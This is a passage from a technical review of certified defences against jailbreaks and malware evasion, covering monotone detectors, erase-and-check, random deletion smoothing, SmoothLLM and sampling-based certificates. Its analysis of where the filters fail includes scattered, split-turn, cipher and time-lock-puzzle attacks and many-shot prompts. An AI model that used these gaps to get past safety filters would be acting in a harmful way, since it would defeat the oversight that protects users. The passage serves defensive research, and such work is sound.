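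Fleshman and colleagues applied the same constraint to MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. Evasion by adding an unused section to the file fell from 95.4% to 0.6%. The remaining 0.6% came from an oversight involving padding. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol, which the network had learned to treat as slightly suspicious, so replacing some of the padding with added content lowered the score. More seriously, *Mal2GCN* (2021), a paper on another malware detector, reports that other researchers later evaded the constrained MalConv with appended content. It attributes this to the layer that turns bytes into numbers, which prevents the network as a whole from being monotone.

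The same could happen with a language filter. If it cuts off inputs that exceed its context window, an attacker can add text until the request falls in the part that gets cut. The proof has to cover every step between the user's input and the filter's decision.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a detector for Android malware. The detector rates each feature of an app separately and keeps only the highest value on each of 200 scales, so harmless features can't cancel out suspicious ones. A final step with no negative weights turns these values into a score. None of the five attack methods tested made the detector miss malware it had previously caught, even by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code. When the final step was allowed negative weights, the strongest attack succeeded in 96.5% of cases.

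The table compares ordinary and monotone detectors when nobody is attacking them. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, malware | detection rate at about 1% false alarms | 75% | 62% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv | accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
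| Fleshman and colleagues, spam from 2006 | accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, spam from 2007 | accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Herzog and colleagues, Android malware | F1 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The losses all occur because a monotone detector can't count anything in a program's favour, so a harmless app that contains all the features of a malicious one must score at least as high. Such overlap is rarer when apps are described in more detail. Herzog and colleagues report that it affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature of each app.

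In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue that there is no real alternative design that avoids these losses. They call a detector robust if an attacker cannot turn "malicious" into "benign" with any number of the changes available to them. They prove that a monotone classifier with monotone features is robust, and that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier with suitably processed features. For the flagging decision alone, the second result follows from the definition, because if a flagged text must remain flagged after every possible addition, the decision is monotone no matter how the filter works internally.

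### Scattered words in ordinary text

Monotone detectors can work for malware because few harmless programs contain everything that makes a malicious program work. But if an attacker can insert words anywhere in a prompt, a detector that flags the passport request must also flag any text that contains the same words in order, which may include a long novel.

Take a request of ten words, each of which makes up one in 1,000 words of ordinary text. Reading from the beginning, you find the first word after 1,000 words on average. The second takes another 1,000 on average, and so on, so the whole request has appeared in order after about

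10 × 1,000 = 10,000 words.

If words occurred independently, 54% of 10,000-word texts would contain the request in this scattered form, as would 99.5% of 20,000-word texts, which are still several times shorter than an ordinary novel.

Mathematicians call this a hidden pattern. *Multiple pattern matching* (2007) gives the example of "adenosine guanine", which contains the letters of "dog" in the right order. *Hidden Words Statistics for Large Patterns* (Janson and Szpankowski, 2020) studies how often such patterns occur in random text and mentions intrusion detection as one application. The number of occurrences grows very fast with the length of the text, because the same words can combine in many different ways. In 10,000 words, the ten-word request occurs about 2,700 times on average.

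A word that occurs once in 100,000 words adds 100,000 words to the average wait, so a request with several such rare words may not appear even in a long novel. But the filter flags a huge number of different requests, many of them in everyday words, and a document needs to contain only one of these requests to be flagged.

A certificate for unlimited scattered insertion would therefore force the filter to flag most long documents. Faster hardware or a better filter would not change this, since these documents count as attacks under the threat model, even though many of them would no longer work as attacks. Nothing would lead a language model reading a novel to pick out ten words from different chapters and answer them as a question. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that used scattered insertion, and covered it mainly to show that their method could handle it.

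*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) describes a monotone detector that works well on a sequence, the log of a running program. Each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. The equivalent for prompts is to require that the request stay in one piece or very few pieces. Harmless documents then trigger an alarm only if they contain a harmful passage in roughly that form.

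### Requests that are harmful only in context

Erasing text can only recover a harmful request if the prompt contains one that is harmful on its own. Suppose a prompt describes the security features of a passport in detail and ends with "how would someone reproduce these?" Neither the description nor the question is harmful alone, so shortened copies that leave out either one are less suspicious than the full prompt.

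The certificate can still apply if the filter classifies the full prompt as harmful. P is then the whole text, and erase-and-check protects it against further additions. But the method now has to check long copies, so the 50-token shortcut no longer works. The filter also has to detect harm that depends on how the parts of a long text fit together, which is much harder than labelling the short requests in AdvBench. *Breaking the Assumptions* audited prompts whose harmful meaning is spread over the whole text and found that erasing 10%, 30% or 50% made no difference to the attack success rate.

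Filters for erase-and-check also have to be lenient with fragments, or they would raise too many false alarms. Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short and incomplete. They also did not train DistilBERT to flag parts of harmful requests, because such parts may be harmless. As a result, the filter misses a harmful request split into several harmless pieces unless the method puts the pieces back together.

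An attacker can spread such pieces over several turns of a conversation, with harmless text in between. Erase-and-check would need about 10²⁴ checks to reassemble four pieces totaling at most 50 tokens from a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Even then, it would catch the attack only if the pieces formed a recognizable request on their own. If the second question only makes sense because of the model's first answer, the user's words alone may never form such a request.

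Coded requests are even harder to catch. A prompt can teach the model a cipher and then make a request in it. The request is unreadable in a copy that omits the lesson, and a copy that omits the request contains only a lesson about ciphers, so the filter would have to decode the message itself.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. The language model has enough time to open it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a filter can't even distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

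Running many fast checks in parallel would not help, because the puzzle's steps must be done one after another. However, Ball and colleagues construct the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, so they don't show that any existing model is vulnerable in this way. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computation as the model, though they argue that such a filter would be as hard to trust as the model itself. Checks on the model's answer avoid the need to decode the prompt but have other difficulties.

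### A many-shot prompt that ends in a plain request

A standard many-shot prompt is one of the easier cases. If the request that follows the example dialogues is plain, has at most 50 tokens and comes at the end, the defender can run the filter on the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last 50. One of these 50 texts is the request, so a filter that flags the request on its own also blocks the full prompt, whether the attacker has added 70,000 tokens or 2 million.

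False alarms are also manageable. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is at most 50 times the chance in a single check, even if the errors are correlated. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag at most 0.5% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues' tests don't show whether a filter can achieve this per-check rate on the endings of long documents, which are often sentence fragments.

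An attacker who knows about this check would put some text after the request. Covering up to 20 tokens there and a prefix of any length takes 50 × 21 = 1,050 checks. The same calculation limits the false alarm rate to at most 10.5%, so the filter would have to be much more accurate. With no limit on the text after the request, an input of 100,000 tokens again needs 5 million checks, and any document that quotes a harmful request raises an alarm.

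The certificate also requires that the last request be harmful by itself. In the many-shot experiments in which Claude 2.0 learned to insult its users, the final question was ordinary. A filter for harmful requests should let it through, so checking the end of the prompt does not protect against that attack.

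## How much inserted text can random deletion certify?

Erase-and-check flags a prompt as soon as one shortened copy looks harmful, so a single mistake by the filter causes a false alarm. Randomized smoothing instead takes a vote over thousands of randomly altered copies. Researchers first used it for images, adding random noise to the pixels. Two nearly identical images have nearly identical noisy copies, so their votes can't differ by much. This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, which makes the method practical for very large models.

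Adding noise to a token makes no sense, but deleting a token does. RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Delete each token of the input independently with probability p, and keep the others in order.
2. Run the classifier on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times, and flag the input if the share of "harmful" labels reaches a threshold v. For a majority vote, v is one half.

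Most classifiers do badly on such fragments, so Huang and colleagues train theirs on randomly shortened inputs.

The method only deletes tokens, but its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions, because deleting tokens from an original text and from its attacked version can produce many of the same shortened copies. If an attacker changes "explain how to forge a passport" to "please explain how to forge a passport", every shortened copy without "please" could have come from either text.

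### From shared copies to a certified radius

Let x be the original text, x′ the attacked text, and z their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. Let a be the number of tokens in x that are outside z, and b the number in x′ that are outside z. Let m be the share of harmful votes for x, and m′ the share for x′.

With probability p^a, random deletion removes all a of the extra tokens from x and leaves a randomly shortened copy of z. With probability p^b, it removes all b of the extra tokens from x′, and the shortened copies of z then have the same distribution as those from x. The classifier labels a share q of these copies harmful.

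For x, the other copies can't contribute more than 1 − p^a to the harmful share, so

m ≤ p^a·q + 1 − p^a, and therefore q ≥ (m − 1 + p^a) / p^a.

For x′, the worst case is that the classifier labels all the other copies safe. This gives the main bound:

m′ ≥ p^b·q ≥ p^(b − a)·(m − 1 + p^a).

If the attacker substitutes r tokens, a and b both equal r, and the bound becomes m − 1 + p^r. No other combination of r edits gives a lower bound. Requiring that it reach v gives the certified radius in edit distance,

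r = ⌊ log(1 + v − m) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.995, a majority vote and 98% harmful votes, the radius is 130.

Pure insertion is simpler. All the tokens of x survive in x′, so a is 0 and b is the number n of inserted tokens:

m′ ≥ m·p^n.

A copy is certain to be free of attack text only if random deletion removes all n inserted tokens, which happens with probability p^n. The certificate covers at most ⌊log(v/m) / log p⌋ insertions. Huang and colleagues' table of radii lists this formula under deletions, because the table describes the edits that turn the attacked text back into the original.

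The guaranteed share shrinks exponentially as the attack gets longer. At p = 0.995 and with unanimous votes for the original, it is 90% after 20 insertions, 50% after 138 and 0.7% after 1,000. After 70,000 insertions, about the length of the longest prompts in the first many-shot experiments, it is around 10⁻¹⁵².

### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, the network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. The table gives their results on one collection of Windows programs, where MalConv alone was 98.9% accurate. The second column gives the largest radius the formula allows with a majority vote, even if every vote agrees.

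| Deletion probability | Largest possible radius, in bytes | Median certified radius | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

For at least half the programs, the radius is at or very near the maximum, so a better detector would hardly raise the median. With a majority vote, the only way to get a much larger radius is to delete more, but going from 99.5% to 99.9% deletion lowers accuracy considerably.

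The detector can cope with such high deletion rates because programs are long. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte program still leaves about 1,250 bytes. But because programs are long, the certificate also covers only very small changes relative to file size. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius is about 0.06% of the file size. The result also depends on the data. On a second collection, accuracy at a deletion rate of 99% was 86.9%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv alone.

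A radius of this size still has some value. Huang and colleagues examined security companies' hand-written rules for recognizing malware and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker can evade a rule by editing those bytes. They also ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Four of these made changes well outside the certified radius. Smoothing lowered the success rate of four of the six, though this is a test result rather than a guarantee.

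The defender can increase the radius for malicious files by lowering the threshold of votes needed for an alarm, since attackers have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious. At p = 0.995, Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of up to 582 bytes for malicious files with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, this corresponds to raising an alarm when about 5% of the copies look malicious. The largest possible radius for harmless files then falls to about 11 bytes.

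### Results on text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to words. Texts are much shorter than programs, so high deletion rates leave very few words to classify. The table shows this for spam messages, which average 228 words, and for news items, which average 38 words and each belong to one of four topics.

| Deletion probability | Largest possible radius, in words | Spam: median radius | Spam: accuracy | News: median radius | News: accuracy |
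|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 97.8% | 2 | 93.3% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.8% | 3 | 91.7% |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 97.8% | 3 | 87.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 25 | 84.2% | 0 | 25.1% |

At a deletion rate of 99%, a 38-word news item loses all its words in 68% of the copies, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. Accuracy is better on spam, partly because the messages are longer and partly because many of their words indicate the same label. Film reviews are about as long as the spam messages, but accuracy on them at 99% was only 68%, with a median radius of 6. The opinion in a review can depend on one word, such as "not", and most copies will be missing that word.

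A large radius may not even be desirable for such tasks. In an example from Huang and colleagues' malware paper, a single substitution turns "He likes cat" into "He hates cat". A certificate with radius 1 would require the same label for both sentences.

*AdaptDel* makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. Its rate for a text of |x| words is

p(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|),

so above a certain length the copies keep k words on average, however long the text is. A second version, AdaptDel+, chooses k separately for each range of lengths. The proof is harder than for RS-Del because an insertion now also changes the rate at which the method deletes the original words. To find the radius, the algorithm tries larger and larger numbers of edits, checking each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, until the bound fails.

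On the spam messages, the mean radius rose from 5.0 words with a fixed rate of 90% to 6.3 with AdaptDel and 12.4 with AdaptDel+, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. (Comparison with the paper's other tables shows that the main results table lists these rows under the wrong dataset name.) Part of the gain may come from deleting more words. In CERT-ED, a fixed rate of 95% already gave a median radius of 10 on the same kind of message, with no loss of accuracy compared with 90%. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, where the task is to predict one of five ratings, the mean radius stayed below 1 with both adaptive versions.

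### Masking words at fixed length

An older way to smooth text hides words instead of deleting them. The defender keeps k of the N words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with blanks. The text stays the same length, so the method suits defense against attacks that substitute words.

If the attacker has substituted r words, the chance that none of them is among the k visible words is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

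where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from N. Copies without a visible attacked word look the same as before, so the attack can change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. With two classes and a vote share m, the majority survives if

m − (1 − ρ) > ½.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition but multiplies 1 − ρ by a factor between 0 and 1, which represents how well the method preserves a text's meaning when it fills the blanks with similar words. A factor of 1 gives the standard condition. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.16 words for mathematical problems, 1.58 for short film reviews and 3.51 for news. These radii cover only substitutions, and they apply to a condensed text, because a language model first selects the most informative words of the input. The certificate does not cover attacks that change which words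 this model selects.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use random masking to defend against jailbreaks. They hide part of the user's message from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leave the developer's instructions visible, and decide by majority vote whether the model refuses. They also fine-tune the model to handle incomplete messages. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

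The certificate in this paper has an error. Its main theorem requires the top class to lead the runner-up by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives 2 − 2ρ, which matches the standard condition. The algorithm uses the weaker threshold, 1 − 2ρ. With two classes, this reduces to m + ρ > 1, which guarantees that some votes for the original decision survive but not that they form a majority.

For example, suppose a request has ten words and each copy keeps seven of them at random. The classifier labels a copy harmful if it contains "forge" or "passport", so 93% of the votes are harmful. An attacker then replaces "forge" with a word that makes the classifier label any copy containing it safe. That word is missing from 30% of the copies, and 7/9 of those contain "passport", so only 23% of the votes are still harmful. The paper's theorem would certify the request against this substitution, even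 though it changes the decision from harmful to safe.

The error greatly affects the radii. The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the standard condition allows, even with unanimous votes and a very long message. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | Accuracy on MMLU |
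|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

When 70% of the tokens are visible, a single substituted token appears in 70% of the copies and can decide the vote. The paper's recommended setting therefore certifies nothing. The weaker requirement doesn't support the reported radii either. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, it allows a radius of at most 7 at this setting, but the paper reports a median of 8 and averages above 14. This error doesn't affect the low attack success rates, which were measured separately.

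The proof also doesn't cover insertions, although Cheng and colleagues include them in their threat model. The proof compares two texts of the same length, position by position, so one word inserted at the front may count as a change at nearly every position.

Text-CRS, a method from 2024, addresses insertions but gives no useful radius in edit distance. It certifies against limited changes to the words' numerical representations, combined with limited reordering, which it measures by adding up how far each word moves. CERT-ED (Huang and colleagues) shows that inserting one word at the start of an n-word sequence can produce a total of 2(n − 1). The other n − 1 words each shift by one place, and the new word, which replaces padding at the end, counts as moving n − 1 places. The certificate allows a total of at most n, which is less than 2(n − 1) for sequences of more than two words, so the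 edit-distance radius is zero.

### The length of the request sets a limit

Raising RS-Del's deletion rate, p, lets it cover longer attacks but also deletes more of the original request. To certify 70,000 inserted tokens with a majority vote, p would have to be at least 0.99999. At that rate, a 50-token request would disappear completely from 99.95% of the copies, leaving the classifier nothing to flag.

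A general limit follows from Huang and colleagues' bound, although the derivation below is not theirs. Assume that the classifier labels an empty copy safe. A request of L tokens becomes empty with probability p^L, so its share of harmful votes is at most 1 − p^L. After n insertions, the guaranteed share is therefore at most

p^n·(1 − p^L).

This expression is small when p is low, because attack text remains in most copies, and when p is very close to 1, because the request is deleted too. It is largest when p^L = n/(n + L), but even then it falls below one half once n exceeds about 0.29·L. With a majority vote, random deletion therefore can't certify inserted text longer than about 29% of the request's length.

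The request "explain how to forge a passport", counted as six tokens, has a limit of one inserted token. Certifying a 20-token suffix would require a request of at least 69 tokens, more than twice as long as the longest in AdvBench. A 250,000-byte program has a limit of about 73,000 bytes, far above any of the malware results.

Labelling the empty copy harmful doesn't help, because the filter would then flag harmless prompts too. If the certificate covers n insertions, p^n must be at least v. A harmless prompt of n tokens becomes empty with the same probability p^n, so its empty copies alone would get it flagged. A filter certified against 1,000 insertions would therefore flag every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens.

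The limit also rests on a very generous assumption, that the classifier recognizes the request from any single word, including "a" or "to". Suppose instead that the classifier needs both "forge" and "passport". Both survive with probability (1 − p)², so after one insertion the guaranteed share is (1 − p)²·p. This is at most 15% for any p, so a majority certificate can't cover even one inserted word. For a request of 50 tokens, the general limit is 14 insertions. If the classifier needs any five of the 50, the limit drops to 3.

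Changing the deletion rate with the length of the input, as AdaptDel does, can't avoid this, because the calculation already uses the best rate for each number of insertions. Keeping a fixed number of tokens in every copy does somewhat better, since no copy is empty. If each copy keeps one token, the chance that the token comes from the request is L/(L + n), which is above one half as long as the attacker adds fewer tokens than the request contains. Keeping more tokens gives the classifier more text but lowers this limit on insertions, to about 0.15·L with five tokens per copy.

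These are limits on what the proof can guarantee. In practice, a classifier may still recognize a harmful request with some attack text mixed in, and the vote may still be correct under a much longer attack. But a certificate computed only from the vote share must cover the worst case, in which the attacker has found a token that makes the classifier label every copy containing it safe. The share of harmful votes then falls to m·p^n.

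### Flagging on fewer votes

A majority is not essential, as the malware experiments with shifted thresholds showed. If the filter flags a prompt when a share v of the copies looks harmful, and v is small, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly

n ≈ L / (e·v),

where e is about 2.718. The table gives the exact limits, again with the generous assumption that any one word is enough to recognize the request.

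| Length of the request | Majority vote | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 19 | 217 |
| 33 tokens | 9 | 105 | 1,197 |
| 50 tokens | 14 | 159 | 1,814 |
| 385 tokens | 113 | 1,228 | 13,971 |

The defender can reach the same result by starting from the received prompt. If a share d of its copies looks harmful, then a share of at most d/p^n of the copies of any request hidden in it by n insertions would look harmful. Blocking every prompt for which this bound is at least one half is the same as blocking every prompt for which d is at least p^n/2.

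For a 50-token request and 70,000 inserted tokens, the threshold would have to be about 1 in 3,800. At the best deletion rate, the copies of the full prompt contain one token on average. Over a third are empty, and about another third contain a single token. The filter would have to label each token of the request harmful on its own. Harmless documents of the same length almost certainly contain some of the same tokens, so the filter would flag nearly all of them.

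If the classifier needs five tokens of the request, single words no longer cause alarms, but the guaranteed share falls to about 3 in 10¹⁷, which is far too low to use as a threshold. The defender would need about 10¹⁷ samples for a 95% chance of finding even one copy that keeps enough of the request. The rule would also become "flag the prompt if any copy looks harmful", which is erase-and-check for scattered insertions, with a random search instead of a complete one.

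Random deletion is inefficient against many-shot prompts because it protects against insertions at every position, while these prompts usually leave the request in one piece. Erase-and-check needs only 50 copies to recover a plain 50-token request that follows 70,000 tokens of examples. With random deletion, the chance that a copy consists of exactly that request is at most about 1 in 10¹⁷⁹.

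## What do certificates based on assumptions or samples say about long attacks?

Random deletion certifies robustness to so little inserted text because its proof has to hold for the worst text an attacker could choose. A guarantee can cover much longer attacks if it rests on an assumption about how attacks behave, or if it only bounds how often randomly sampled attacks succeed.

### Voting on answers to scrambled prompts

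*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the defence that scrambles characters in the prompt, relies on an assumption about attacks. It started from the observation that the suffixes found by GCG are fragile. These suffixes worked in 98% of cases on Vicuna, an open model, and in 51% on Llama 2. Randomly replacing 10% of the characters in each suffix cut these rates to less than 1%.

The defence works as follows:

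1. Make N copies of the prompt. In each copy, replace a share q of the characters, at random positions, with random characters.
2. Let the model answer every copy, and let a judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the harmless answers.

With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. The defence multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies and makes the answers somewhat worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

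The certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", which means that it fails if k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has T characters, s of which belong to the attack, and each copy has M = ⌊qT⌋ replaced characters. The chance that exactly i of these fall within the attack is

C(s, i)·C(T − s, M − i) / C(T, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives the chance b that a copy breaks the attack. (A random replacement sometimes matches the original character, which lowers b slightly. Robey and colleagues account for this, but their formula mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i).) The number of copies that break the attack then follows a binomial distribution, so the defence succeeds with probability

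Σ C(N, t)·b^t·(1 − b)^(N − t), for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

This calculation is correct for any k-unstable attack, but attackers can use other kinds. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request until it works, depends more on meaning than on exact characters, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to target SmoothLLM itself and found the adapted attack no stronger than ordinary GCG. That is encouraging but proves nothing about other attacks.

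### Attacks that fail gradually

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one. It assumes that once k or more characters of the attack have changed, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance b that a copy breaks the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the earlier sum.

To choose k and ε, the paper measures how the success rate falls as more characters change. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fitted curves are

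0.292·e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013 for i scattered characters, and

0.165·e^(−0.112·i) + 0.043 for i characters in one block.

The table gives the success rates that these curves predict.

| Characters changed | Scattered | In one block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Both curves level off above zero. PAIR's curve generally declines more slowly and levels off at a higher value, so the same ε requires a larger k.

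In the paper's worked example, a company wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks. The prompt has 240 characters, including 100 of attack text, and each copy has 24 replaced characters. With ε at 5%, the curve for scattered changes gives k = 6. At least six of the 24 replacements fall within the attack with probability 97.8%, so b is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. The paper suggests ten copies. By the formula, two would meet the target, and ten would stop 99.998% of attacks. Block replacement could not reach the same ε, because the curve requires 28 changed characters and the block has only 24.

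The figure of 99.998% is probably far too optimistic. The formula treats each copy as a separate chance to break the attack, but the measured 5% is an average over many attacks. If one attack in 20 survives almost any scrambling and the other 19 never do, the average is also 5%, but the defence stops only 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. The curves may level off because of a few such attacks, or because of judging errors. Robey and colleagues note that some judges count a confused reply to a scrambled prompt as a successful jailbreak.

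### A guarantee that improves with length

For a fixed k, the SmoothLLM certificate gets stronger as the attack gets longer. The table shows this for a 73-character request, the average in Robey and colleagues' Llama 2 calculations, with k = 8, ten copies and 5% of characters replaced.

| Attack length, in characters | Characters replaced per copy | Chance that a copy breaks the attack | Chance that the defence succeeds |
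|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 8 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 150 | 11 | 47% | 54% |
| 200 | 13 | 89% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 53 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Random deletion's certificate weakens as the attack gets longer, but SmoothLLM's only requires the scrambling to change eight of the attack's characters, which is more likely in a longer attack.

A many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens has roughly 280,000 characters, so replacing 5% of them changes about 14,000. If eight changes were enough to disable the attack, SmoothLLM would be practically certain to succeed. Eight may be enough for a GCG suffix, which depends on an exact string, but a many-shot prompt demonstrates the same behaviour hundreds of times. With 5% of characters replaced, about 77% of five-letter words remain intact, and a reader can guess many of the others. SmoothLLM can give ordinary users useful answers only if the model can interpret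 scrambled text, and such a model can presumably interpret the scrambled examples in an attack as well.

Even disabling most of the examples might not be enough, since much shorter many-shot prompts also worked on Claude 2.0 in many cases. Scrambling is even less likely to help when the added text is already meaningless, like the filler that worked on Llama-3.1-70B. These are inferences from how the attacks work, and neither Robey and colleagues nor *Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested SmoothLLM on many-shot prompts.

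A more plausible assumption for repetitive text is that the attack fails once some share of its characters, say 10%, has changed. In a long attack, the share of replaced characters is almost exactly q, so the attack fails on nearly every copy if q is above the required share and on almost none if q is below it. Length no longer helps the defender, who would have to replace more characters and accept worse answers.

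### Certificates for randomly drawn prompts

Another approach makes no assumption about why attacks fail. The tester defines a probability distribution over prompts, draws n of them independently, and counts how often the model misbehaves. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns this count into a range that contains the true failure rate with a chosen confidence. If no failures occur, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

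1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% therefore takes 299 prompts without a failure, and certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers are the same whether the prompts have 20 tokens or 100,000, so length affects only the compute needed to run the model.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this method to biased answers. They give a model two versions of a prompt that differ only in the person's gender or race, add the same random prefix to both, and compare the answers with an automatic detector. Because some prompt will always produce a biased answer, they certify a probability rather than try to cover every input.

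The tests used several kinds of prefix, including a string of 100 random tokens. Another kind starts from a well-known jailbreak, randomly mixes in instructions from a second one, and replaces about 1% of the tokens. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of unbiased answers for 250 prompts about professions, with 50 samples per certificate.

| Model | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
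|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The bounds for random tokens are about as good as this method can provide. When none of the 50 samples contains a biased answer, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the test can't distinguish a model that is biased in 1% of cases from one that never is. The results also depend on the detector, which agreed with human judgment in 76% of cases.

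Mistral looks nearly perfect with random prefixes and very poor with mixed jailbreaks. Both certificates can be correct because each describes only its own distribution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token prefixes. Even if 10⁴⁰⁰ of them were perfect jailbreaks, the chance of drawing one at random would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. An attacker who searches for a jailbreak needs to find only one, and the certificate doesn't measure how hard that is. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their certificates as measures of average behaviour.

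For many-shot prompts, a tester could draw the examples, their order and their number at random. The certificate would then cover long prompts, but only those in the distribution the tester sampled from. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, seemed safe with 16 to 256 examples but fails at 512. A certificate for 16 to 256 examples could have correctly shown a low failure rate without revealing the failure at 512.

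Sampling works better for proving that a model is unsafe. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining prompt distributions. They find with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts they define. *BEAVER* (2025) reports that, based on 300 prompts, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models. An attacker can exploit failure rates this high by drawing prompts from the same distribution.

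Rare failures are much harder to measure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a sample contains no harmful answers, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer is zero. That bound is no evidence that harmful answers are impossible, and getting a more informative one may take an enormous sample.

### A filter with a certified miss rate

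*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to certify a safety filter. The filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to answer "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". The developer sets a limit on the share of attacks the filter may miss. An automatic search then looks for instructions that let through as many harmless texts as possible within this limit.

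When choosing among many candidate sets of instructions, one may look good by luck. One version of the method addresses this by writing 20 sets before using the certification data and dividing the permitted risk of error among them. Another keeps rewriting the instructions in response to test results, but strictly limits the information the search gets from the certification data.

In the main test, attackers had hidden instructions inside otherwise harmless documents. With the second version and GPT-5.4-mini as the filter, setting the miss-rate limit at 10%, 20% and 30% led to miss rates of 1%, 14% and 18% on new data. At those limits, the filter let through 78%, 85% and 89% of harmless texts. A separate check with GPT-4o-mini used 50 splits of the data at each of two limits. The method certified a filter in 99 of the 100 runs, and the miss rate on new data stayed within the limit in all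 99.

These results support the guarantee for the kind of data in the sample. Jawad and colleagues state that the bound does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter, and that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate it. The documents in this test had at most 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, so the certificate doesn't apply to long prompts. A new sample could include long prompts, but the bound still wouldn't cover adaptive attackers.

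### Repeated attempts

A certified failure rate applies to one attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks in erase-and-check. With a failure rate of 1% and 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The table gives this chance for other values, assuming the true failure rate is as high as the certificate allows.

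| Attempts | Certified at 1% | Certified at 0.1% | Certified at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
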